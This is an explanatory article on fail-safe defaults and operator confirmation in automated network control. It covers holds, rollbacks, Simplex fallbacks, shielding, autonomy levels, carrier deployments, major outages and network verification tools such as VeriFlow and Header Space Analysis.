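# Fail-safe defaults and operator confirmation in automated network control

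## What is a fail-safe default in automated network control?

A fail-safe default is what a system does when something in it goes wrong and nobody has yet decided how to respond. In automated network control, software changes the settings of routers, switches and radio masts with little or no human help. Its fail-safe default is to stop making changes, leave the network in a condition that engineers can check, and refer the decision to a person, who must confirm any further change. This default applies when measurements contradict each other, or when the output of a model of the network, often one learned from data, becomes unreliable.

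Carriers, the companies that run public networks, automate mainly to save money and to find and repair faults faster. Those were the leading reasons in a survey of 125 people at 80 companies that the telecommunications industry association TM Forum conducted for its benchmark of autonomous networks (AN). TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* also attributes the overwhelming majority of outages to human error during changes, but gives no figures. The software that carriers hope will replace this error-prone manual work depends on data of doubtful quality. Survey respondents rated data quality as the hardest of their data problems, and 61% called it very challenging.

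### How a network is controlled

A router holds a forwarding table, a list that pairs destination addresses with outgoing links. When a packet (a small block of data with an address on it) arrives, the router forwards it by looking up the address and sending the packet out on the matching link. Control means deciding what the tables should contain. Routers do part of this themselves by exchanging messages about which links work, and engineers do part of it by hand. A growing share is done by a controller, which is software, with or without an AI model, that decides on the network's configuration.

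In *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a general arrangement in which each part of a network sends telemetry to a controller and has control interfaces through which the controller can change settings. Telemetry consists of measurements and status reports from devices and hosts, including traffic counters, alarms, logs and a map of how devices are connected. The network state is the configuration and forwarding behaviour of the devices at a given moment. A control action is any step that changes this state, including one that undoes an earlier step.

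A script that runs fixed steps without checking the results works in an open loop. In a closed loop, the controller measures, decides, acts and measures again, so the result of one action can trigger the next. This allows a network to correct itself overnight without an operator, but it also means that one wrong measurement can cause a wrong action that changes the network, and the new measurements can then trigger further actions.

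Because the forwarding table is stored in the router, the router can keep forwarding packets when the controller crashes, loses its connection or deliberately stops. If it couldn't, stopping would be a poor default, since every pause in control would also cause an outage. But a stopped controller no longer updates the table, so if a link breaks, the router may keep sending packets into it unless it has a backup path of its own. Some routing protocols also delete routes when the session that delivered them times out, so engineers have to configure and test for continued forwarding.

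### Trigger, safe state, gate

The design has three rules. One, the trigger, is the condition that takes the controller out of normal operation. It fires when there is a telemetry conflict, meaning two or more measurements that cannot all be true of the network at the same time. It also fires when model confidence falls, which is an estimate of how likely the model's output is to be right. This estimate is useful only if someone has checked it against outcomes, because a model can assign 95% confidence to answers that are right half the time.

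The safe state is the state the network stays in, or returns to, once the trigger has fired. Many machines fail safe by switching off, but a network can't, because that would be the outage everyone wants to avoid. In the simplest safe state, a hold, the controller keeps the present network state and takes no further control actions. Engineers also call this "fail static". The main alternative is a rollback, which restores a recorded earlier configuration, usually the most recent one that somebody checked and found to work (the "last known good").

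The confirmation gate blocks a control action until an operator, the person responsible for the network at that moment, approves it. The controller can only propose control actions, not carry them out. When a case is unresolved, the controller sends it to the operator with the evidence, which is called escalation to a human.

A team can adopt any of these rules without the others, and the gaps differ:

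- With a trigger and a hold but no gate, the controller freezes when its measurements disagree and resumes by itself once they agree, even if they agree because both are now wrong.
- With a gate but no trigger, every proposal goes to a person, and a proposal built on contradictory data looks like any other.
- With a trigger and a gate but no defined safe state, the controller may halt halfway through a change, with some routers on the new configuration and some on the old.

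In October 2026, a team from the IT company Infosys won a TM Forum hackathon in Dallas with a prototype that monitors autonomous operations, stops them when they breach predefined limits, and sends the decision to a human for approval, according to TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing*. The prototype ran in a simulated telecom environment, so the result doesn't show how often operations would breach these limits on a live network.

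### Four routers and one contradiction

In an example network of four routers, A, B, C and D, every link can carry 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s). Router A sends 60 Gb/s to D through B. A second path from A to D, through C, already carries 50 Gb/s of other traffic. The controller then receives a status report that link A–B is down, but the traffic counters show 60 Gb/s crossing it.

A failed link carries no traffic, so at least one of the two measurements is wrong. The controller cannot determine which from these two alone. A software fault on router A could have produced a false status report, or the counter reading could date from just before the link failed. The controller can leave the 60 Gb/s where it is or move it to the path through C.

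| | Link A–B is up (the report is false) | Link A–B is down (the report is true) |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | All traffic arrives | 60 Gb/s lost |
| **Move the traffic to the path through C** | 110 Gb/s on 100 Gb/s links: at least 10 Gb/s lost, for no benefit | 110 Gb/s on 100 Gb/s links: at least 10 Gb/s lost instead of 60 |

Moving the traffic breaks the rule that no link may carry more than its capacity. This rule is an invariant, a property that must always be true of the network. The path through C has 50 Gb/s to spare, but the move needs 60 Gb/s. Some of the resulting loss affects traffic that was already on that path and had nothing to do with link A–B, so a false alarm on one link harms customers on another.

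Holding does no harm if the report is false, but gives the worst result in the table if it is true. In this design, "safe" therefore means only that a hold protects the network from the controller's own mistakes. A hold does not repair a real fault, so the loss continues until an operator answers.

### The strict form and bounded autonomy

In the strict form of the design, every control action requires confirmation, including a rollback. A strict controller therefore cannot return to the last known good state by itself, and a hold is the only safe state it can reach unaided. When the measurements of link A–B contradict each other, the controller leaves the 60 Gb/s where it is and shows the operator both measurements. It may also propose moving the traffic. It can still reread the counters or send a test packet across the link, because neither step changes the network state. The trigger remains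 useful even though every action needs confirmation, because without it the operator would receive a high-confidence proposal to reroute and no sign that half the evidence contradicted it.

Under bounded autonomy, operators list low-risk actions that the controller may take alone, and every other action needs an operator's confirmation. The listed actions are called pre-authorised actions, because an operator has approved them in advance for stated conditions. Suppose the list lets the controller move up to 40 Gb/s away from a link with a reported fault, provided that the new path stays below 95% of its capacity. In the four-router network, the path through C would then carry 90 Gb/s and the path through B the remaining 20. If the report were false, no traffic would be lost. If it were true, the network would lose 20 Gb/s instead of 60. This holds only if the path through C was already carrying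 50 Gb/s, and that figure also comes from telemetry. Operators therefore have to decide whether the list still applies after the trigger has fired.

Zhang and colleagues use the term "control delegation" for whether a system's output is advisory, requires human approval, or takes effect automatically within an authorised scope. They treat this as separate from how well the system reasons. In their view, making a controller much better at diagnosing faults and drafting changes does not settle when people should trust it to change the network state.

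T-Mobile, the US mobile carrier, uses bounded autonomy in its Dynamic CX software, which prepares the mobile network for crowds at matches, concerts and graduations. A separate routine powers equipment down at night to save energy, so the two conflict when a crowd gathers unexpectedly at midnight. According to Fierce Network's *T-Mobile claims Level 4.5 autonomy with new AI-powered Dynamic CX* (2026), a conflict-resolution module then checks where the traffic is coming from, and Dynamic CX overrides the energy-saving routine without operator confirmation. Unlike the router example above, which involved conflicting measurements, this one involves conflicting goals. A mistaken override would mostly waste electricity, so the action is a natural candidate for a list of those allowed without confirmation.

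Scale also pushes carriers away from the strict form, in which every change needs confirmation. Verizon's closed-loop platforms have executed more than 70 million network configurations, according to Constellation Research's *Verizon aims for autonomous network* (2026). NVIDIA, a chip maker that sells software for building such systems, recommends a middle course in *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI*. It suggests explicit approval thresholds in higher-risk domains, so that operators review proposals before any change to the production network.

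### Levels of network autonomy

Carriers rate how automated their networks are on a scale from 0 to 5. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) divides network operation into five activities and states whether people, the system, or both perform each one.

| | Level 0: manual | Level 1: assisted | Level 2: partial | Level 3: conditional | Level 4: high | Level 5: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
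| **Execution** | People | Both | System | System | System | System |
| **Awareness** | People | Both | Both | System | System | System |
| **Analysis** | People | People | Both | Both | System | System |
| **Decision** | People | People | People | Both | System | System |
| **Intent** (setting the goal) | People | People | People | People | Both | System |
| **Where it applies** | – | Selected scenarios | Selected scenarios | Selected scenarios | Selected scenarios | All scenarios |

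At Level 2, the system follows fixed rules for particular pieces of equipment. At Level 3, it adjusts to changing conditions in certain parts of the network and helps people make decisions, and from Level 4 up it makes the decisions itself.

The confirmation gate belongs in the decision row. A controller under the strict form fits Level 3, where the system prepares the decision and a person makes it. Level 4 fault management is bounded autonomy in practice, although fully automatic decision-making would seem to leave no room for a gate. TM Forum's target there is automatic repair of faults that need no site visit, with manual review for "certain ones", and automatic handling of at least 90% of sub-scenarios. The table has no row for contradictory telemetry or for a safe state, so two carriers at the same level may have quite different fail-safe defaults, or none.

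A level applies to a scenario, which TM Forum defines as one type of work in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio network. For example, Telecoms Tech News (2026) reports that the Australian carrier NBN Co earned a Level 4 validation in June 2026 for handling atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals. The system uses software from the equipment maker Ericsson to predict the degradation, isolate the cause and apply a fix, including automatic rollback, without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". A telemetry conflict would presumably fall outside that flow.

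### Where carriers stand in late 2026

TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026) reports that TM Forum's chief executive, Nik Willetts, counted 53 Level 4 validations at 20 carriers, up from 15 at six, with 87% from Asia. He gave the figures at TM Forum's Innovate Asia 2026 event. Whole networks lag far behind. In TM Forum's survey of 80 companies, 21% of respondents placed their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier, and TM Forum puts most carriers between Levels 2 and 3. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026) reports these figures alongside a much gloomier finding from the consultancy Accenture that 79% of carriers are still at Level 0 or 1. In an IBM survey, 6% reported Level 4.

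Such figures come largely from carriers' self-assessments, and TM Forum has found its own evaluation tool too subjective. Tests on live networks are beginning to supplement it. PR Newswire's *China Unicom Completes the World's First Standardized Live-Network Assessment of Autonomous Networks* (2026), a press release, reports that China Unicom scored 3.8 for fault management in what it presents as the first commercial assessment of this type for a core network. The carrier's system successfully diagnosed 98.3% of cases. A fail-safe default matters most for the remaining 1.7%, provided the system can recognise them.

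AT&T and T-Mobile, two of the largest US carriers, both let software change their networks. In Reuters' *AT&T, T-Mobile tighten AI guardrails as autonomous networks remain years away*, from 23 October 2026, AT&T's chief technology officer, Jeremy Legg, said handing entire networks to AI was still "years away" because complex problems require human intervention. AT&T's software analyses trouble tickets to identify potential fixes and sometimes makes the repair itself. For other work, the company's agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks) correlate telemetry, find root causes and propose code patches, but a human engineer oversees and approves the outcome, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Turns to Autonomous AI Agents to Slash Fraud*.

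T-Mobile's software adjusts antennas automatically when nearby cell sites fail. T-Mobile told Reuters that during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, the software restored coverage to about 66% of customers within an hour and 90% within eight hours. Fierce Network reported around 30,000 antenna changes. Waiting for an operator to confirm each one would have defeated the purpose of automating them. For incident handling, T-Mobile's *T‑Mobile Wins Two TM Forum Awards for AI-Native Network Innovation* (2026) describes a joint industry project that uses AI agents to assist staff and "keeps people in the loop".

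Neither carrier gave Reuters a list of network changes that only a human may approve. The "human oversight" that AT&T mentioned to Reuters concerns access to data. Legg distinguishes routine problems from complex ones, but does not specify who, or what, recognises that a problem has become complex. Carriers elsewhere make a similar distinction. Telecoms Tech News reports that none of the 50 that the research firm TeckNexus tracks had removed the human reviewer from exception handling, which deals with cases that do not fit the automated routine.

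## Which state should the controller fall back to?

Once a trigger fires, the controller can hold, roll back to the last known good configuration, hand over to a simpler controller that engineers trust, or isolate the device that appears faulty. Filters and access checks need their own default for when they stop working. They can fail open and let everything through, or fail closed and let nothing through. Under the strict form, an operator must approve in advance every fallback except a hold.

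| Fallback | What it assumes | How long it stays safe | What happens to traffic | Needs a control action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | The present state is acceptable, and devices keep forwarding without the controller | Until a link fails, demand shifts or devices delete their routes | Nothing at first, then possible loss or congestion | No |
| **Roll back** | The earlier configuration still suits today's links and demand | As long as a hold that starts from the restored state | Possible loss while devices change over | Yes |
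| **Hand over to a simpler controller** | The simpler controller is sound, and its paths can carry the load | Through link failures, until demand exceeds what its paths can carry | Moves to paths that may be longer or more crowded | Yes |
| **Fail open** | Unwanted traffic does less harm than blocked traffic | Until unwanted traffic arrives | Everything passes | Yes |
| **Fail closed** | Blocked traffic does less harm than unwanted traffic | Indefinitely for whatever the filter protects | Legitimate traffic stops too | Yes |
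| **Isolate the device** | The fault lies in that device, and its neighbours have spare capacity | While few devices do it at once | Moves to the neighbours | Yes |

### Only a hold needs no control action

Engineers can check whether a fallback changes the network state by comparing the devices' configuration and forwarding behaviour just before and after it. A hold changes neither. A rollback rewrites the configuration, a simpler controller computes new paths, isolation moves traffic onto neighbouring devices, and a filter that fails open or closed starts to treat packets differently. These last four all alter the network state, so the strict rule applies to them even though their purpose is safety.

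The same test applies to protective rerouting, which devices perform by themselves. An engineer stores a backup path in a router. When the router detects that a link has failed, it switches to the backup within milliseconds, before a controller could gather telemetry or an operator could read a message. The switch changes forwarding behaviour, so it is a control action. It complies with the strict rule only because the engineer approved it in advance for a stated condition, the failure of that link. If the rule required confirmation each time, every cut fibre would cause an outage until an operator confirmed the switch.

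An approved backup path may not have room when it is needed. In the four-router network, suppose an engineer stored the path through C as the backup for link A–B when C carried no other traffic. If A–B failed today, switching to the backup would overload that path, just as a move by the controller would.

A hold therefore stops the controller but leaves the devices free to make repairs that an operator has pre-authorised. *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026) proposes a similar division for AI systems that repair routers. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, and has no official standing. The draft bars the AI system from acting when two or more critical anomalies in routing measurements appear in the same collection cycle. Such a pattern suggests that the routers are already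 working out new paths, and an automated change could interfere and worsen the instability.

The draft also requires the system to take no action and escalate to a human whenever it is uncertain whether an action would help. Smith and Pai argue that a missed repair generally does less harm than a wrong one, but in the four-router network, holding does more harm than acting if link A–B is really down.

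### How long a hold stays safe

*Orion* (Ferguson, Gribble and colleagues, 2021) describes the software that controls Google's data-centre and long-distance networks from servers separate from the switches. When enough switches stop responding, Orion enters "Fail Static", its version of a hold. It keeps sending traffic towards them until their status changes or an operator intervenes. In the designers' experience, such holds are fairly common and almost always appropriate, because the cause is often a broken control connection or a fault in the controller's own software, neither of which directly affects forwarding.

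But a hold becomes less suitable as the network changes. *Unsafe at Any Speed?* (Mogul, 2018) gives the example of Bandwidth Enforcer, a Google system that measures demand and tells hosts how fast they may send. If it stops, the hosts keep their last limits. As demand changes, those limits become too loose in some places and too tight in others, so some links become congested while others are partly idle. This hold has no clear expiry point, and the harm it does depends on how fast demand changes.

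A hold can also end abruptly, as it did at Google on 2 June 2019. Two misconfigurations and a bug combined to make maintenance software stop the network's controllers in several locations at once. Google Cloud (2019) reported that the network was designed to "fail static" and ran normally for several minutes without its controllers. Then some of the affected locations lost the routes between them that depended on the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which routers use to share which addresses they can reach. This cut capacity sharply, and four cloud regions became inaccessible. In another region, packet loss reached 33%.

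The switches could mostly still forward packets. In slides on the outage, Ferguson and colleagues attribute the route withdrawal to a gap in the fail-static design for BGP and note that the failure was larger than networks of that time were designed to tolerate. Google had built a hold for its own controllers, but the hold also depended on a protocol that could remove routes without a new decision from the controllers.

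The exact length of the hold is uncertain. In its incident report, Google Cloud puts the start of the maintenance event at 11:45 and the first effects on users between 11:47 and 11:49, which suggests a hold of two to four minutes. But some packet-loss figures in the report begin at 11:38. By any of these timings, the hold was far too short for the repair. Capacity did not begin to return until 15:19, about three and a half hours after the event started, partly because congestion hampered the engineers' tools.

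Google promised to extend the fail-static period, but it also had to deal with a hold that didn't end by itself. The software that controls its virtual private network (VPN) gateways, which carry customers' encrypted connections, had entered a fail-safe state to protect existing gateways from potentially incorrect changes. In three regions, engineers had to release it from that state, and gateways there recovered at 16:30, 50 minutes after those in the fourth inaccessible region. A controller that can enter a hold therefore also needs a tested way to leave it.

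The type of route also matters because static routes, which engineers configure beforehand, can survive longer without a controller but adapt less when the network changes. A Google Cloud incident report describes a disruption during a software rollout to VPN traffic on dynamic routes, which control software learns and updates. Traffic on static routes continued normally.

### Rolling back to the last known good state

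A rollback is appropriate when a recent change caused the fault, but it assumes that the earlier configuration still suits the network. Suppose last week's configuration in the four-router network sent the 60 Gb/s from A through C, when that path carried nothing else. Restoring it today would overload the path, which now carries other traffic. Even without that problem, a false report about link A–B would not justify a rollback, because no configuration change caused the contradiction.

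Smith and Pai limit this risk by requiring the system to record the target's state immediately before each action. If it can't record the state, it must not act. After the action, it collects fresh telemetry. If the target's condition has not improved, it automatically restores the recorded state and calls a human. A state recorded minutes ago is more likely to suit the network than one from last week, but the system still relies on measurements to determine whether the action helped.

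Under the strict form, the operator would have to approve this rollback along with the original change, for instance by starting a timer that undoes the change unless somebody confirms it. The recorded configuration must also survive the failure. In the 2019 outage, stopping all the controllers in several locations destroyed configuration data. Engineers had identified the cause by 13:01, but the rebuilt configuration did not begin to roll out until 14:03. Google Cloud said afterwards that controllers would store their configuration persistently, and expected this to cut recovery time by an order of magnitude.

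### Handing over to a simpler controller: Simplex

Engineers in other fields often pair a complex controller with a simple one. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed this idea into the Simplex architecture, which lets a system use software too complex to verify while keeping its critical properties under the control of verified software.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the principle with a sorting example. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, while a small verified component prevents it from altering the items and checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead, so the list always comes out sorted no matter how badly the fast program performs.

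A control system lacks such a convenient check, because often nobody can establish whether a command is correct. Simplex asks instead whether the system would remain recoverable after the command. Let *x* be the present state of the system, *u* a command and *f*(*x*, *u*) the state that would follow. Let *R* be the set of states from which the simple, verified baseline controller can keep the system safe. The switching rule then works as follows:

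1. The advanced controller proposes *u*.
2. A monitor predicts *f*(*x*, *u*).
3. If *f*(*x*, *u*) lies in *R*, the system executes the command, even if nobody knows whether it is a good one.
4. If *f*(*x*, *u*) might lie outside *R*, the system rejects the command and the baseline controller takes over.

If the system starts in *R* and every accepted command keeps it there, the baseline controller can always take over successfully. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses Boeing 747 control laws that have been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary controller can handle.

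The guarantee holds only if faults in the complex software do not corrupt the monitor or the baseline controller, and the baseline runs on time and works correctly under every fault the design allows for. A later variant, *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021), removes the requirement to verify the baseline in advance and relies on checks while the system runs. Another, *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018), adds a rule that can also switch controllers based on the output of an uncertainty monitor.

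Mogul suggests a similar fallback for networks. A central controller normally performs traffic engineering, spreading traffic over several paths according to their capacity. If the controller stops, the routers revert to IS-IS, a protocol they use to exchange information about links and compute shortest paths themselves. Unlike a hold, this fallback can respond when another link breaks.

The baseline's weakness is capacity, because ordinary shortest-path routing ignores current load. Suppose IS-IS preferred the path through C in the four-router network. The advanced controller can use both paths, which together can carry 200 Gb/s, but the baseline would put all the traffic on one 100 Gb/s path. The network already carries 110 Gb/s, so it is outside *R* before anything fails. To keep the handover safe, the carrier would have to limit traffic to 100 Gb/s or add links, and either would sacrifice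 much of the efficiency that justified the advanced controller.

### Filtering actions before they execute: shielding

A shield checks individual actions and leaves the advanced controller in charge. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed it for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, 2017). Engineers write down what must never happen and supply a simplified model of how the environment can behave. An algorithm computes the shield from these before the learner starts.

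The shield can come before the learner and give it a list of safe actions to choose from at each step. Or it can come after the learner, check the chosen action, and replace it only if it is unsafe. In a network under the strict form, the replacement would also need approval because it is a control action. A shield could therefore reject an unsafe proposal but would then have to hold.

The algorithm computes the shield by treating control as a game against an environment that may make any move the model allows. A state is safe only if the system can avoid the forbidden outcome whatever the environment does. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, where the shield has to slow the car well before the edge, while braking can still prevent the fall.

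This requirement to look ahead makes shields stricter than a check of the next state alone. In the four-router network, no link is over capacity at 60 and 50 Gb/s. But if the rule also requires the network to carry all its traffic after any single link failure, the present state is already unsafe, because the remaining path would have to carry 110 Gb/s if A–B failed. A shield with this rule would have had to reject the last 10 Gb/s before it entered the network. The same state would pass under a rule that permits some loss. The guarantee therefore depends on how good the rule and the model behind it are.

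### Why both transfer imperfectly to a network

Simplex and shielding require the current state to be known accurately enough to predict the next one. A network controller may lack that information just when it needs a fallback. Orion classifies each switch as healthy, unhealthy or unknown. An unknown switch has stopped communicating, but there is no other evidence of a fault. It may have failed, or it may be unable to reach the controller. Ferguson and colleagues describe such losses of contact as fairly common at Google's scale, and firm evidence that a switch is unhealthy as fairly rare. If conflicting telemetry triggered the fallback, the monitor that checks whether the state is in *R* may be reading the same conflicting data.

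In Mogul's example, a faulty router falsely reports that a link is 100% full. Bandwidth Enforcer responds by lowering the limits on how much hosts can send. The reported load stays at 100%, so Bandwidth Enforcer keeps lowering them until no traffic flows. A shield that checked only for overloaded links would allow every reduction, because sending less never overloads a link. Extra copies of the controller would not help, since they would all receive the same false report.

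The handover is also harder for a network than for an aircraft, which can pass control from one program to another. A network has to switch many routers, which may receive their instructions at different times. For a while, some routers follow the old paths and others the new, and packets can loop between them. Even if the old and new configurations are both proven safe, some mixtures of the two may not be.

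Networks also have several controllers. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, identify distributed architectures, multiple control domains and changing dependencies as obstacles to applying Simplex in telecommunications. One controller may raise throughput by using more resources while another switches resources off to save energy. Each decision can pass its own safety check, yet together they can degrade the service. A decision may also become unsafe after approval because another controller has changed the conditions it depended on. Belter and Głąbowski propose recording these conditions with each decision and rechecking the decision when any of them changes, but they present this as a direction for research.

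### Fail open or fail closed

When a filter fails, letting traffic through and blocking it can each do harm. *Safe(r) Limited Domains* (Kumari, Alston and colleagues, 2026) examines protocols meant for use only inside a particular network. Such networks often rely on filters at every edge to keep internal traffic in and outside traffic out. This design fails open, meaning that a configuration error or a full hardware table can disable the protection while packets keep flowing. Because service continues, the failure may go unnoticed.

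Failing closed makes the fault obvious, but it also blocks legitimate users. During Google's 2019 outage, existing services on Cloud Endpoints, a product that manages access to customers' programs, in effect held their last state by continuing with the configuration they already had. Services created after the disruption began had no earlier configuration to use, and requests to them failed because the default was to refuse requests when the access system was unreachable. Customers could change a setting to fail open instead.

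An emergency rule should depend on what the filter protects. A carrier might fail closed for a connection to its billing records and fail open for a filter that only limits nuisance traffic. The operators' own access is a special case because if a filter locks them out, they cannot confirm the action that would restore it. Smith and Pai therefore prohibit any automated action that could compromise management access to a device, however serious the fault appears.

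### When every device takes the default at once

Isolating one faulty device is sensible because traffic can go around it, but it may not be sensible when many devices isolate themselves. Suppose *n* parallel switches can each carry *c*, and the total traffic is *T*. After *k* switches leave service, the rest can carry all the traffic only if (*n* − *k*)*c* ≥ *T*. With ten switches of 100 Gb/s each and 700 Gb/s of traffic, three can leave without loss. If a fourth leaves, at least 100 Gb/s of traffic is lost. If each switch follows its own rule, it cannot detect how many others have already left.

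Orion's controller chooses a fallback based on how many switches have stopped responding. If only a few have, it routes around them. Ferguson and colleagues call this "Fail Closed", though the term here does not refer to filtering traffic. Once routing around more switches would remove too much capacity or cut off part of the network, the controller keeps sending traffic to them. The threshold depends on how much spare capacity the network has. The designers consider a central controller better placed to make this choice than individual devices because it can observe failures across its whole domain. If the controller itself stops, this protection is lost and the devices' own defaults determine what happens.

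On 8 November 2023, fail-safe defaults took down the network of the Australian carrier Optus. A scheduled upgrade at an international exchange caused routing information to arrive by a different connection. According to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*, the volume of information reached a preset safety limit on almost 90 routers, which all disconnected themselves from the core network. This protected each router from overload but removed every level of redundancy, and an estimated 10.2 million subscribers lost service.

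Optus had not knowingly approved this behaviour. *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*, from iTnews, quotes a submission in which Optus described the limits as default settings. Its chief executive told the Senate that the team was unaware of the failsafe and had not identified the simultaneous shutdown of all 90 routers as a risk. Cisco, which made the routers, said they had performed as configured. A supplier's default that the operator doesn't know about does not count as a pre-authorised action, even when the device follows its settings exactly.

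A limit that made each router keep its existing routes and ignore any extra ones would have been closer to a hold. Some destinations might have become unreachable, but the routers would have stayed connected. Optus had to reboot about 100 devices at 14 sites. The outage began at 4:05 a.m., home internet started to return at 10:38 a.m., and Optus declared the outage over at 4 p.m.

Facebook's outage of October 2021 followed a similar pattern. The company's smaller facilities house name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. Facebook (2021) explained that each server stops advertising its own address over BGP if it can't reach the company's data centres, since that normally indicates a bad connection. This rule works well when one site is isolated, because requests then go to a healthy site elsewhere. But a bug in an audit tool had let through a command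 that took down the whole backbone linking the facilities to the data centres. Every site stopped advertising its addresses, so none remained to take over.

If Facebook's name servers had stayed reachable, its names would still have resolved, but most of the services behind them would have been unreachable. Failing name lookups were the first symptom Cloudflare saw, according to its *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*. The monitoring company ThousandEyes saw errors both before the lookups failed and after they worked again, and concluded that the problem went beyond the name servers. Withdrawing the name servers therefore made a severe outage worse but was not its only cause.

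Holding can also be the wrong default for a device whose users could connect to another network. When Optus lost its core network, its 4G and 5G towers shut down automatically, but some 3G towers stayed on the air even though they could not carry calls. A government review concluded that phones near those towers did not always look for another carrier's network, so some calls to Australia's emergency number, Triple Zero, failed. Optus first put the number of failed emergency calls at 229, then corrected it to at least 2,697. The safe state for a tower that has lost its core network is to stop transmitting, so that phones can connect to a network that still works.

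## How can a safe state be verified?

Engineers can call a network state verified once it passes five checks. Each check needs different evidence, and a network can pass some and fail others. The table applies the checks to the four-router network, where the controller is holding because of the contradiction about link A–B.

| Check | How engineers test it | Result for a hold in the four-router network |
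|---|---|---|
| **The devices are in the recorded state** | Read configurations and forwarding tables back from the devices and compare them with the record | Passes if they match |
| **The state satisfies the invariants now** | Model where packets go and how much each link carries | Capacity passes, at 60 and 50 Gb/s on 100 Gb/s links. Delivery is unknown, because A–B may be down |
| **It would still satisfy them after one more failure** | Remove each link from the model in turn | Fails, because one path would have to carry 110 Gb/s |
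| **Every step into the state is safe** | Check each mixture of old and new settings that can occur on the way | Passes, because a hold has no steps |
| **The operator can reach the devices to leave the state** | Log in to each device | Uncertain for router A if its replies travel over A–B |

### Comparing the devices with the record

The record can differ from the network in several places. The controller's database holds the intended configuration. The router holds a running configuration, calculates a forwarding table from it, and copies that table into the chip that forwards packets. A command can get lost, an engineer can change a router by hand, or a software bug can leave the chip with an entry that doesn't match the running configuration. Comparing the intended configuration with the running one reveals the first two faults but not the third.

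Some verifiers start from forwarding tables. Khurshid, Zou and colleagues (2013) argue in *VeriFlow* that these tables are closely tied to the network's actual behaviour, so checking them can expose bugs in router software that an analysis of configurations would miss. Engineers can, however, analyse configurations before any router loads them. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* introduced Batfish, a tool that works out the forwarding tables a set of configurations would produce. On two large university networks, Batfish found many violations of the properties tested. The operators confirmed most of these as configuration errors and fixed several within a day.

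Reading a router's state back does not depend on traffic counters or link-status reports, so it remains useful when those conflict. But the router's own software produces the reply, so a fault in that software could affect both how the router forwards traffic and what state it reports.

### Modelling where packets go

A verifier calculates what would happen to every possible packet, since nobody could send them all. In *Header Space Analysis*, Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown (2012) treat a packet's header, the part that holds its addresses, as a string of bits. A pattern such as 10xx, where x can be 0 or 1, describes a group of headers. They model each device as a function *T*(*h*, *p*), which takes a header *h* arriving at port *p* and returns the packet's outgoing headers and ports. Another function, Γ, moves a packet unchanged from one end of a link to the other, and returns nothing if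 the port has no connection.

To test whether A can reach D, the verifier starts with all possible headers at A and applies these functions hop by hop along every path. Suppose A forwards headers that match 10xx to B, and B forwards only those that match 1x0x. The headers in both groups match 100x, so only 1000 and 1001 get through. If no headers are left when the calculation reaches D, A cannot reach D. Running the functions backwards from D gives the headers A would have to send, and engineers can use one of them in a real test packet.

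The same model covers the other common properties. A loop exists if a packet can return to a place it has already passed through and keep circulating. Traffic is lost if a device has no onward path for a packet it should deliver. Two customers are isolated if no packet from one customer's part of the network can reach the other's.

### How VeriFlow checks a change

Khurshid and colleagues designed VeriFlow to run such checks on every change before it takes effect. The tool sits between the controller and the devices, intercepts each new forwarding rule, and examines only the packets that the rule could affect.

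Suppose the controller wants router A to send all addresses that begin with 11 (written 11.0.0.0/8) to C. Router C has a default rule that sends traffic to D. It also has a leftover rule that sends addresses beginning with 11.1 (11.1.0.0/16) back to A. VeriFlow would check the change as follows:

1. It looks for existing rules on any device that overlap with the new one, and uses them to divide the affected addresses into equivalence classes. An equivalence class is a group of packets that every device treats alike. Here there are three ranges: the addresses that begin with 11.0, those that begin with 11.1, and everything from 11.2 upwards.
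2. For each class, it builds a forwarding graph, with an arrow from each device to the next. The lowest and highest ranges go A → C → D. The middle range goes A → C → A, because the routers in this example apply the most specific rule that matches.
3. It follows the arrows in each graph to test the invariants, and finds a loop in the middle range.

The new rule would therefore cut off only addresses that begin with 11.1. VeriFlow can drop such a rule, or install it and alert the operator. Under the strict form, only dropping the rule is acceptable.

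The prototype does not support rules that rewrite packet headers. Its graphs also omit information that some performance checks would need, such as the size of devices' packet buffers.

### Capacity and the next failure

Forwarding graphs show where packets go but not how many there are, so the capacity invariant needs a further calculation. If *d*ᵢ is the volume of traffic stream *i*, then for every link,

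Σ *d*ᵢ (over all streams that cross the link) ≤ capacity of the link.

The four-router network currently passes. If link A–C fails, its 50 Gb/s of traffic moves to A–B, which already carries 60 Gb/s, and overloads that link by 10 Gb/s. Losing C–D has the same effect, and losing A–B or B–D overloads the path through C by the same amount. Each of the four single-link failures breaks the invariant, but a reachability check would still pass because A would still have a path to D.

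Holding has therefore been verified as safe for now, but not after the next failure. If the status report about A–B is true, one of the four failures has already happened and router A has not yet responded to it.

The same problem appears in larger networks. *TEL* (2020) simulates the failure of every link in two network layouts, COST239 and AttMpls, under two methods of choosing paths. With both methods, the calculated load on some links exceeds 100% after certain failures.

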